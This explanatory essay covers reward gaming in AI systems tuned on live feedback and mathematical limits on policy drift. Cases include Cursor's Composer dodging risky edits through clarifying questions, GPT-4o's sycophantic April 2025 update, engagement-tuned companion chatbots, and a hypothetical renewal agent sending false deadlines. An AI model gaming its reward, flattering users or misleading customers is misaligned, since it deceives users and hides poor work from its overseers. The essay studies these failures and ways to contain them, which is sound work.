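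Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix, because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request, and a flat penalty on questions would encourage guessing. A better reward would eventually score another question lower than an attempt, but because of a quirk, Cursor's never did. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates fall sharply if nobody intervenes. Cursor caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though it has not published the new formula.

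Cursor also reports an A/B test, in which random groups of users get different versions. With the retrained Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

The clarifying questions could also have raised the figure for lasting edits. Suppose Composer makes 80 safe edits, of which 72 last, and 20 risky ones, of which 8 last, for an overall rate of 80%. If it replaces half of the risky edits with questions, 76 of 90 edits last, or 84%, but the code is no better. Cursor does not report whether the two groups in its test had the same rate of editing. The drop in dissatisfied messages is some evidence against this explanation, since needless questions would annoy people.

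### Do real users make gaming harder?

Jackson and colleagues concede that gaming is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, but argue that it is also harder to do successfully. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and are less forgiving, so each attempt at gaming becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model. That is correct, but gaming is only a problem where the reward fails to capture what users want.

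Users can correct the model in this way only if they notice the harm and the metric records it. Neither of Cursor's examples meets both conditions. A programmer whose request ended in a broken tool call probably noticed, but Cursor discarded the example. A programmer who got a reasonable-sounding question had little reason to complain. Cursor found this second problem by tracking editing rates across many sessions, which no single user could have done.

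The argument works better for code that crashes or ignores the request, because programmers notice those faults quickly and say so. It is weakest for faults that surface late, because Composer currently gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. An edit that opens a security hole counts as a lasting edit even if nobody finds the hole for a year. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, after which users will judge finished work instead of single edits. This should bring some of the slower faults into the reward.

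What users notice also depends on what they already know. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users describe catching flattery by testing the chatbot on things they could judge for themselves, such as the quality of their own writing. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't test the chatbot this way.

A fast loop also leaves people little time to react. With a new version every five hours, a trick that first raises the reward on a Friday evening could go through a dozen rounds of training by Monday morning. Once someone notices the trick, the speed helps, because a corrected reward takes effect just as quickly.

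### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it on its own.

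Changes that are harmless one at a time can do harm together. Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 1 point. Any one change leaves the frank reply a point ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply a point ahead, so training will favour it. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI similarly explains that the changes it made together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

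OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The thumbs signal probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

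The update generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. That test used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which reflect the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so it could not show that approval had stopped indicating good advice. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Although some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, people at OpenAI, rather than an automatic loop, decided to release it because of the positive signals from users.

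OpenAI then monitored the release for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

A press account, The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, puts more of the blame on engagement metrics. It summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which reported that ChatGPT's managers treated daily and weekly return rates as key measures of success. A version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI's own account differs in saying that hands-on testers had not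 explicitly flagged sycophancy, but in both accounts a favourable metric outweighed people's doubts.

The newspaper also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was live for only a few days, so these cases are not a measure of its effects. The Decoder notes that the March version OpenAI went back to also had problems with sycophancy.

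### Why people rate flattery highly

A thumbs-up signal favours flattery only if people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether they do. In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot endorsed what they had done for a randomly chosen half of them, but not for the rest.

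People who talked to the affirming version rated its replies about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants in these experiments often described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest, so many apparently didn't notice the flattery, which is a further problem for Cursor's argument.

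The study also found that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions an average of 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to average results of 48%, 51% and 47% on three sets of prompts. The 51% comes from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by definition. The 49% is therefore best read as a gap in percentage points.

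Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. They found that people prefer endorsement to disapproval, which doesn't mean that people want as much endorsement as possible. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a limit to this preference. They had 1,500 people make economic choices, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, after chatting with either an ordinary chatbot or one prompted to be more sycophantic. The ordinary version was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

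The two results are consistent if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. A loop tuned on ratings would then settle at a moderate level of flattery, and the ratings would not show that anything was wrong. The type of conversation may also matter, since someone who has just described a family quarrel probably wants support more than someone choosing between investments does.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found less damage than most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted. On average, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning and made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The extra sycophancy influenced decisions by weakening this effect, but the information in the replies outweighed it. The experiment didn't cover personal conflicts, where Cheng and colleagues found harm.

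### Has sycophancy declined since 2025?

In a 2026 study, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward greater sycophancy in newer models. This counts against the fear that competition is making models more flattering, but it doesn't show a clear decline in sycophancy or that companies have fixed the problem.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in longer conversations, where a simulated user sends five messages, reacts to each reply and keeps pressing for the answer they want. A model fails if it gives in to insistence alone, but it may change its answer when the user supplies real evidence. The judge separately scores whether the model responds accurately to the user's feelings, which some earlier tests counted as sycophancy.

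Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in. When told to put accuracy first, they held their position, but their replies became cold and dismissive. To make the benchmark hard, Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and kept one that another model had failed, if there was one. The benchmark's failure rates therefore don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, or whether it has become rarer since April 2025.

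Researchers usually test models through an API, the interface meant for programmers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that consumer apps may add their own instructions and moderation, which can change the replies. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by changing the system prompt, which contains such instructions. API tests could miss a fix like this, or harm caused by the app's instructions.

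### Companion chatbots tuned for longer conversations

Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tuned these chatbots for engagement. The researchers trained a reward model on up to 24 million chatbot replies, labelled by what each user did next. For example, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking, or as bad if the user asked for a different reply. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies at each turn, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 4, which moves the policy by at most about 0.64 nats per reply.

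In A/B tests, even this small amount of selection raised average conversation length by up to 70% and the share of users still active after 30 days by more than 30%. One of these tests compared three reward models, each against the same chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
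| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved 30-day retention the least. Chai usually ran the 30-day test only on versions that had set a new record for conversation length. Under that rule, it would probably have rejected the reward model in the second row, which raised retention by twice as much as the one in the first. An operator that optimizes a metric it can measure quickly can therefore miss gains in a slower one, even when both are commercial.

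Irvine and colleagues regard entertainment as the purpose of such chatbots. They measured conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention, but not whether users were better off for talking longer. Their results don't document any harm, but their process would not have detected it. People ran the tests and chose among the versions. The team planned to automate more of this by alternately retraining the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

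Speed alone may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages in Cursor's A/B test of Composer, where responses came 10.3% faster. In Chai's tests, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, with the stated aim of encouraging "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe what followed. The outcome metric was a points system in which a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers depended on how closely the people involved were connected. People chose the weights, and the ranking algorithm then favoured posts that it predicted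 would earn points.

Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually leave. The new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. It also had some good effects, since people found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy.

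But a furious comment could earn as many points as a kind one. BuzzFeed told Facebook that its most divisive posts were spreading best and that its staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. These accounts are self-reported, and BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because it had lost traffic. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. But its own researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

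Much of the gaming here came from people outside the company. Publishers and political parties learned what content the ranking rewarded and wrote more of it, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. An operator can inspect its own model but has to infer what thousands of outside writers have learned.

In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had declined. In spring 2020, the company reduced the weight of predicted comments and reshares further down the chain of sharing, but only for posts about civic and health topics. In 2021, it began expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely political content was to draw comments and shares.

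Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero, after which users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* notes that all five new reactions, including "love" and "haha", had counted for more than a like, although some reports gave the impression that Facebook had given extra points only to anger.

### Worse search results that earned more

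A metric can reward bad behaviour before any system has learned to exploit it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Those users made over 10% more distinct queries each and brought in over 30% more revenue. They had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become relatively more useful.

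Bing's senior executives had set revenue per search and Bing's share of all searches as long-term goals. The Microsoft team knew about the bug, so nobody mistook the result for an improvement. An automatic loop tuned on either metric would have kept the change.

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

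A search engine's total queries can rise when its results get worse. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so the total depends on sessions per user and queries per session. A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Sessions per user should go up, because satisfied users come back, but queries per session should usually go down, because people want to find their answer quickly. If worse results raise queries per session by 12% and reduce sessions per user by 2%, total queries still rise by almost 10%.

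Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user as the main metric to raise. They warned against simply minimising queries per session, because that number also falls when people give up. In a later experiment, described in Bing (2013), the team tried to raise revenue without worsening measures of user engagement. Adding extra links to ads raised revenue but worsened those measures. The team then showed fewer ads per search, which removed the harm and still left a gain of tens of millions of dollars a year.

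The error can last much longer when no known bug explains the result. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads at Amazon won their A/B tests and stayed up for months, until the company could show that they were reducing customers' long-term happiness and its revenue.

### Sales and support agents

These cases are public because the people who ran the systems described them or a newspaper obtained internal documents. A company has little reason to disclose that its sales or support agent games its metric, so there would be few public reports even if such gaming were common. The evidence is limited even for Composer and the GPT-4o update, because the technical details come from the companies themselves, without raw data or an outside check.

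We can still work out what a particular payment scheme would reward. Suppose a vendor earns a fee for every conversation its support agent resolves, and a conversation counts as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a day. Out of 100 customers, the agent solves the problem for 60 and passes the other 40 to a person. If it learns to make reaching a person tedious, 15 of those 40 might give up. The vendor would then bill for 75 resolutions instead of 60, although the agent had solved no more problems.

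This example is invented, but it resembles what Composer learned to do with broken tool calls, because in both cases some failures no longer count as failures. The client could limit the damage by treating silence as an unknown result, asking a sample of silent customers whether they got help, and basing payment on their answers.

### Repairing a metric after gaming

An operator that discovers gaming has to repair both the metric and the policy that learned from it. Cursor corrected its reward and let further training undo the behaviour, which is practical when a new version takes five hours. OpenAI restored an earlier version of the model, which is faster when millions of people are already using a bad one. But a rollback doesn't change the metric, and retraining on the same mixture of signals would probably produce a similar model. OpenAI therefore also promised changes to its feedback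 and its release process, including tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for users, and a commitment to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

People often resist repairs to a gamed metric because removing the gaming usually lowers the number, which makes the repair look like a mistake to anyone who still judges by it. In 2020, a Facebook team that was trying to correct a points system called MSI proposed extending its repair beyond civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

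Many operators switch to a slower metric, as Bing did. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when the harm becomes obvious over time, as it does when a search engine keeps giving poor results.

Measuring return visits may not discourage flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the affirming chatbot, and according to the *New York Times* account, HH won because users returned at a higher rate. A search engine can treat repeat visits as a sign of satisfaction because people who get bad results tend to leave. But people who get flattering advice may come back for more, so the metric would continue to reward flattery.

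## Limits on how far behaviour may move

The operator has to notice that a metric is being gamed before repairing it, and the repair takes time. A limit on how far the agent's behaviour may move applies in the meantime, and the operator can set one without knowing which behaviour will go wrong.

A *per-update cap* limits the difference between a new policy and the one it replaces. An *anchored limit* restricts the total difference between the current policy and a reference policy, a fixed version that people have reviewed. A *closed menu* lists the only changes the agent may make.

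### Capping each update

A per-update cap requires D(π_t, π_{t−1}) ≤ δ in every round, where π_t is the policy after round t and D is some measure of the distance between two policies.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include such a cap because they estimate which actions beat the average from data that a recent policy collected. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that staying close to that policy keeps the estimates reliable enough to improve it. Trust-region methods hold the KL divergence between successive policies below δ. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, instead uses the ratio π_t(x)/π_{t−1}(x) for each action x. It clips the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 when it scores an update, so moving an action's probability further does not improve the score. Some ratios still end up outside the range because clipping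 does not forbid larger changes.

Suppose the company with the invented renewal agent lets no style of message increase its share by more than 5 percentage points a round. False deadlines start at 1% of messages, so the cap permits up to 51% after ten rounds. The actual share is lower because the loop's early steps are smaller than 5 points. It reaches 9% in round four, with or without the cap, and 39% in round ten, compared with 72% without the cap. By round 20 it reaches 89%, about eight rounds later than it would have without the cap. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to look at the messages.

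A cap on how fast a style may spread has no effect if it is larger than the loop's own steps. The loop never multiplies a style's share by more than about 1.8 in one round, so a cap that allows a share to triple each round would never stop an update. Even if the loop took larger steps, false deadlines could go from 1% to 81% in four rounds under that cap.

The loop in fact already contains a penalty for moving. Suppose each round picks the policy that maximises

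average renewal rate − β · KL(π_t, π_{t−1})

The solution multiplies each style's share by exp(renewal rate/β) and rescales the shares. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(20 × renewal rate), the same as in the loop's rule. The penalty fails to contain the drift because each round measures it from the latest policy. Twelve rounds therefore give the same result as a single penalty one-twelfth as strong, measured from launch. If the company always measured the full penalty from the launch version, false deadlines would not rise above 1.8%, however many rounds it ran.

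### Anchoring to a reviewed version

An anchored limit replaces π_{t−1} with the reference policy π_ref. The simplest form is a KL budget:

KL(π_t, π_ref) = Σ π_t(x) · ln(π_t(x)/π_ref(x)) ≤ K

A KL penalty, like the one in AdLlama's training, is a softer limit. It discourages divergence without forbidding it, so training accepts any divergence that raises the metric by more than the penalty. Kwa and colleagues note that some systems adjust the penalty's weight, β, during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty work more like a fixed limit.

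Take a budget of 0.1 nats for the renewal agent. If the agent spends it all on false deadlines and leaves the other styles in proportion, their share p satisfies

p · ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/0.99) = 0.1

which gives p of about 8%. The loop also raises the share of urgent but true messages, so it would exhaust the budget with false deadlines at 6.8%. Further rounds would not change this.

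A KL budget usually limits the average divergence over all customers, however, so an agent can stay within it while greatly changing how it treats a few of them. Suppose the original policy sends a false deadline 1% of the time, and the tuned agent sends one to every member of a 2% minority and treats everyone else as before. The divergence is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats for the minority but 0.09 on average, so the policy stays within the budget. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned this kind of policy when 2% of its users were exploitable. An operator worried about targeting has to apply the limit in each situation separately.

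### Capping how much likelier a message may become

A ratio cap does this. It requires, for every message x in every situation s,

π(x | s) ≤ c · π_ref(x | s)

Let h(x) be the harm a message does, with zero for harmless ones. Then

average harm = Σ π(x) · h(x) ≤ Σ c · π_ref(x) · h(x) = c × (average harm under the reference)

So the tuned agent can do at most c times as much harm as the reference version. This limit holds even if the operator does not know which messages are harmful or how harm relates to the metric. With c = 3, false deadlines cannot exceed 3% of the renewal agent's messages.

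Jessica Taylor based an agent design on this idea, the *quantilizer*, which is summarised in *New paper* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A q-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. It scales up the probabilities in that fraction to total 100%, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the reference. Taylor showed that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. She also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies whose costs stay that low. Intuitively, this is because a quantilizer raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions as far as the limit allows.

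The guarantee covers harms that the score leaves out. In the terms of the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*, the hidden part of an action's value is never positive in Taylor's original setting.

A quantilizer with q = ⅓ would send 3% false deadlines, 27% urgent messages and 70% plain ones. Renewals would rise from 10.1% to 10.4%, and true value would fall by 0.03. The loop with the KL budget of 0.1 nats reaches the same renewal rate, but its true value falls by 0.3, ten times as much, even though the quantilizer's mix is further from the reference, at 0.15 nats of KL divergence. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer would send 10% false deadlines and 90% urgent messages, for 11.2% renewals and a true value of 9.85. At q = 0.01, every message would carry a false deadline, so the guarantee of at most 100 times the harm would be useless, although it would still hold.

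Best-of-n sampling can make a reply at most n times as likely, because a reply can be chosen only if it is among the n candidates. Chai's app chose among four candidates, so it could send no reply more than four times as often as the underlying chatbot would have written it. This limit holds only while that chatbot stays the same. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain it on its own conversations, and if the retrained chatbot fully imitated the selected replies each time, four rounds would permit a factor of 4⁴, or 256.

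The table compares what each limit allows the renewal agent after ten rounds. Urgent but true messages, which start at 9%, are the best of the three styles for the company.

| Limit | False deadlines, at most | Urgent messages, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points a round | 51% | 59% |
| Ratio of 3, reset every round | 100% | 100% |
| KL budget of 0.1 nats from launch | 8% | 24% |
| Ratio of 3 from launch | 3% | 27% |
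| Closed menu without false deadlines | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows the drawback of anchoring. A distance limit restricts good changes as well as bad ones. The closed menu avoids this drawback, but only because somebody already knew that false deadlines were harmful and could remove them.

### Where the guarantee runs out

A ratio cap of c allows the tuned agent to cause harm up to c times as often as the reference version, so the operator has to measure the reference version's rate. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen messages from the reference version and find no false deadlines, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. With c = 3, the tuned agent's rate then stays below about 0.3%. If the reference version misleads one customer in twenty, the same cap allows the tuned agent to mislead up to three in twenty.

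Harm can also build up over several messages. Suppose one false deadline is a nuisance, but a customer who gets three in a row cancels. Under the reference, one customer in a million gets three in a row. If the cap of c = 3 applies to each message separately, the factors multiply, so the permitted rate rises to 27 in a million. Over ten messages the factor would be about 59,000. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this compounding is one way that can happen. The operator therefore has to apply the cap to the whole sequence of messages over which harm accumulates.

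The proof also assumes that the harm from each message is fixed. If each false deadline does more harm when false deadlines are common, total harm can exceed three times the original level.

An operator will eventually want more improvement than the anchored limit permits, and the natural step is to approve the current version as the new reference. Each reset multiplies the bound by c, so a company that resets every quarter with c = 3 permits a factor of 81 within a year, unless reviewers remove the harmful messages before each reset.

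### Rare messages and extreme scores

The rarer a behaviour is at the start, the more a KL budget allows it to multiply. If false deadlines had started at 0.01% instead of 1%, a budget of 0.1 nats would let them rise to 2.3%, or about 226 times their original share. A ratio cap of 3 would limit them to 0.03%.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues show how bad this can get when the metric sometimes contains enormous errors. The key condition is that the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are rare but not exponentially rare. If the agent produces some output a fraction α of the time, and the reference produces it with a much smaller probability q, the divergence is roughly

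KL ≈ α · ln(α/q)

Suppose the score of a message exceeds t points by mistake with probability 1/t³. Raising the share of messages that score over 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 points to the average and moves behaviour by 0.15 nats. Raising the share that score over a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 10 points, but moves behaviour by only 0.0003 nats. By targeting rarer and more extreme errors, the agent can raise its average score as much as it likes while its behaviour barely moves by this measure. If the probability instead shrank exponentially, as e^−t, both changes would move behaviour by about 10 nats, so targeting more extreme errors would not reduce the movement.

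Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors there are always policies with an arbitrarily high average score, almost no KL divergence, and no more true value than the reference policy. The proof does not show that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think training that trades the score off against KL divergence would more likely increase both the score and true value, but under a fixed KL cap they expect almost no gain in true value.

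Each renewal counts as 0 or 1, so the renewal agent cannot exploit this weakness. An agent tuned on revenue might, because one mistaken ten-year contract can outweigh thousands of ordinary sales. Kwa and colleagues say that bounding the score prevents this failure but can create another. In their example, a stock-trading agent would become insensitive to huge gains and losses if its reward had a ceiling and a floor. A ratio cap also prevents the original failure, since the agent could send a one-in-a-billion message at most three times in a billion.

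Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger of the two. The scores mostly looked roughly normal, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have diverged from the original by over 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is reasonable evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

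A KL limit is not always enough, even when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty keeps increasing true value. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues explain this by arguing that error and true value are not independent, because whatever earns a mistakenly high score also tends to be bad. False deadlines fit this explanation because they bring in renewals by misleading people.

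### Measuring distance by the situations an agent reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes two changes to the usual KL penalty. Designers usually choose a metric because it rises and falls with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. The paper therefore defines a correlated proxy as a metric that has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. Optimising the metric can then break that correlation, as in extremal Goodhart.

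The first change is to measure distance with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the agent's own behaviour. An action that has become 100 times as likely counts as ln(100), or 4.6, in the KL average and as 99 in the chi-squared average. If a KL budget and a chi-squared budget each let false deadlines rise from 1% to 8%, the KL budget would let them rise from 0.01% to 2.3%, and the chi-squared budget would let them rise from 0.01% to only about 0.7%.

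The second change is to compare the situations the two policies reach as well as their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin pump. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty for language models compares only actions. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one reply, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

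With distance measured this way, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(true gain)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [(metric gain)/σ_M − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here σ_R and σ_M are the standard deviations of the true reward and the metric under the reference policy. When the bracket is positive, true reward must have risen. The operator can calculate the metric gain and estimate the distance, but can find r only by measuring the true reward on some of the reference policy's behaviour.

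For the renewal agent, the correlation r between renewals and true value depends heavily on how common false deadlines were at the start. If they began at 0.01% of messages, r is 0.88, and the theorem's guarantee holds for a sufficiently cautious update. If they began at 1%, r is −0.53, so the renewal rate does not qualify as a proxy and the theorem does not apply.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, in a chatbot task, and in a toy grid world. The table gives the median true reward for all but the grid world, and higher is better. The chatbot figures compare KL and chi-squared penalties on replies.

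| Task | Reference | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a limit, every agent ended up far worse than its reference. Both kinds of penalty prevented this, and the chi-squared penalty usually allowed more improvement. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was within the variation across training runs.

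The table also shows how much improvement a limit can prevent. The chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the available gain in the traffic and glucose tasks but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures are optimistic for all the methods, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. An operator who could measure true reward well enough to choose that strength would have less need for a proxy.

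### A reference that only imitates trusted people

The reference version of a language model is often itself trained, for example to imitate a company's best copywriters. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to such an imitation and still depart from the behaviour of the people it imitates.

KL divergences do not add up like ordinary distances. Suppose the copywriters never write false deadlines, while the model trained on their work writes them 1% of the time. The copywriters' divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, so by the usual measure the model has learned well. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the copywriters, because it sometimes does what they never do.

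Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem is worst in new situations. A careful predictor that has no data on how the copywriters deal with, say, a company bankruptcy has to give some probability to many strategies, especially simple ones, including a simple strategy for raising the metric. If that strategy has a probability of one in a million, the agent can adopt it permanently while diverging from the predictor by ln(1,000,000), or about 14 nats, over its whole life. The limit therefore has to be tight over the agent's lifetime, not just for a single message.

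More training data helps very little. In the researchers' mathematical model, new situations that are simple to describe keep turning up, and the safe KL budget grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument assumes an ideal predictor that no computer could run. To check it in practice, the researchers used reinforcement learning to tune a language model, with a penalty for moving away from the Mixtral base model. Mixtral tended not to assign very low probabilities to simple behaviour, and the tuned agent exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

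Total variation distance, which measures changes in probability directly, is even worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that it fails even when the reference imitates the trusted people perfectly. A limit in percentage points, like the 5-point cap, treats a rise from 0% to 5% the same as a rise from 40% to 45%, so it lets the agent start doing things the reference never did. Under a KL budget or a ratio cap, anything the reference never does stays at 0%. Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that asks a person for help when it is uncertain instead of guessing. In theory this avoids the problem, but nobody yet has a practical version to test.

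### Small edits to instructions

All of these limits require someone to work out how likely a message is under two versions of the agent. That is easy with three styles of message and harder when the agent rewrites its own instructions. A limit on how many words may change in those instructions would have let through the rule that led Das and colleagues' agent to disclose a medical appointment. It would also block a long but harmless reformatting.

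Sengupta counts any edit to the agent's instructions or tools as one unit of distance, whatever its content, and estimates the edit's effect from results after deployment. This at least avoids the mistake of measuring an edit by its length. But one unit could be a corrected typo or a rule that changes every later answer.

An operator can instead compare what the two versions write. If the model reports the probability of its own output, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over a sample of the new version's replies estimates the KL divergence. A sample can easily miss a change that affects only a few users. To enforce a ratio cap without relying on a sample, the system can check each reply before sending it. It sends the reply with probability min(1, c · π_ref/π), and if it rejects the reply, it sends a new one generated by the reference version. This guarantees that no reply is more than c + 1 times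 as likely as it would be under the reference version.

A cap is hard to set for long replies because small changes in each token's probability multiply. If an edit makes each of 200 tokens only 3% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 370 times as likely, and the check will usually replace it. A cap loose enough to allow ordinary rewording may therefore be too loose to prevent much harm.

### Limits that protect the metric

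A conservative bandit has a reassuring name, but its limit protects something else. It must keep its total reward, at every point, above a fixed fraction of what a default policy would have earned:

reward so far ≥ (1 − a) × (default policy's reward over the same period)

With a = 0.05, a company could explore new messages without ever falling more than 5% behind on renewals, which limits how much money it can lose on experiments. The rule doesn't prevent false deadlines, which raise renewals and so build up a surplus that lets the algorithm explore more freely. To protect customers, the company would have to apply the same rule to a measure of harm, such as refunds.

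### Closed menus

If an agent may mix the items on a closed menu in any proportion, Skalse and colleagues' exception for finite sets of policies does not apply, so some mixtures may still score higher while being worse. But no mixture can do more harm on average than the worst item on the menu. People have to understand each item well enough to approve it, which is straightforward for a fixed text but less so for an instruction to a language model.

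Sengupta's menu is a list of k short written strategies, such as "explore broadly" or "smallest diff". Before each task the agent draws one at random and adds it to the prompt of its frozen model. Tuning changes only the scores θ that set the probabilities:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j)

One of the design's update rules penalises divergence from both the previous policy and a reference policy, which limits the change in each update and the overall drift from the reference.

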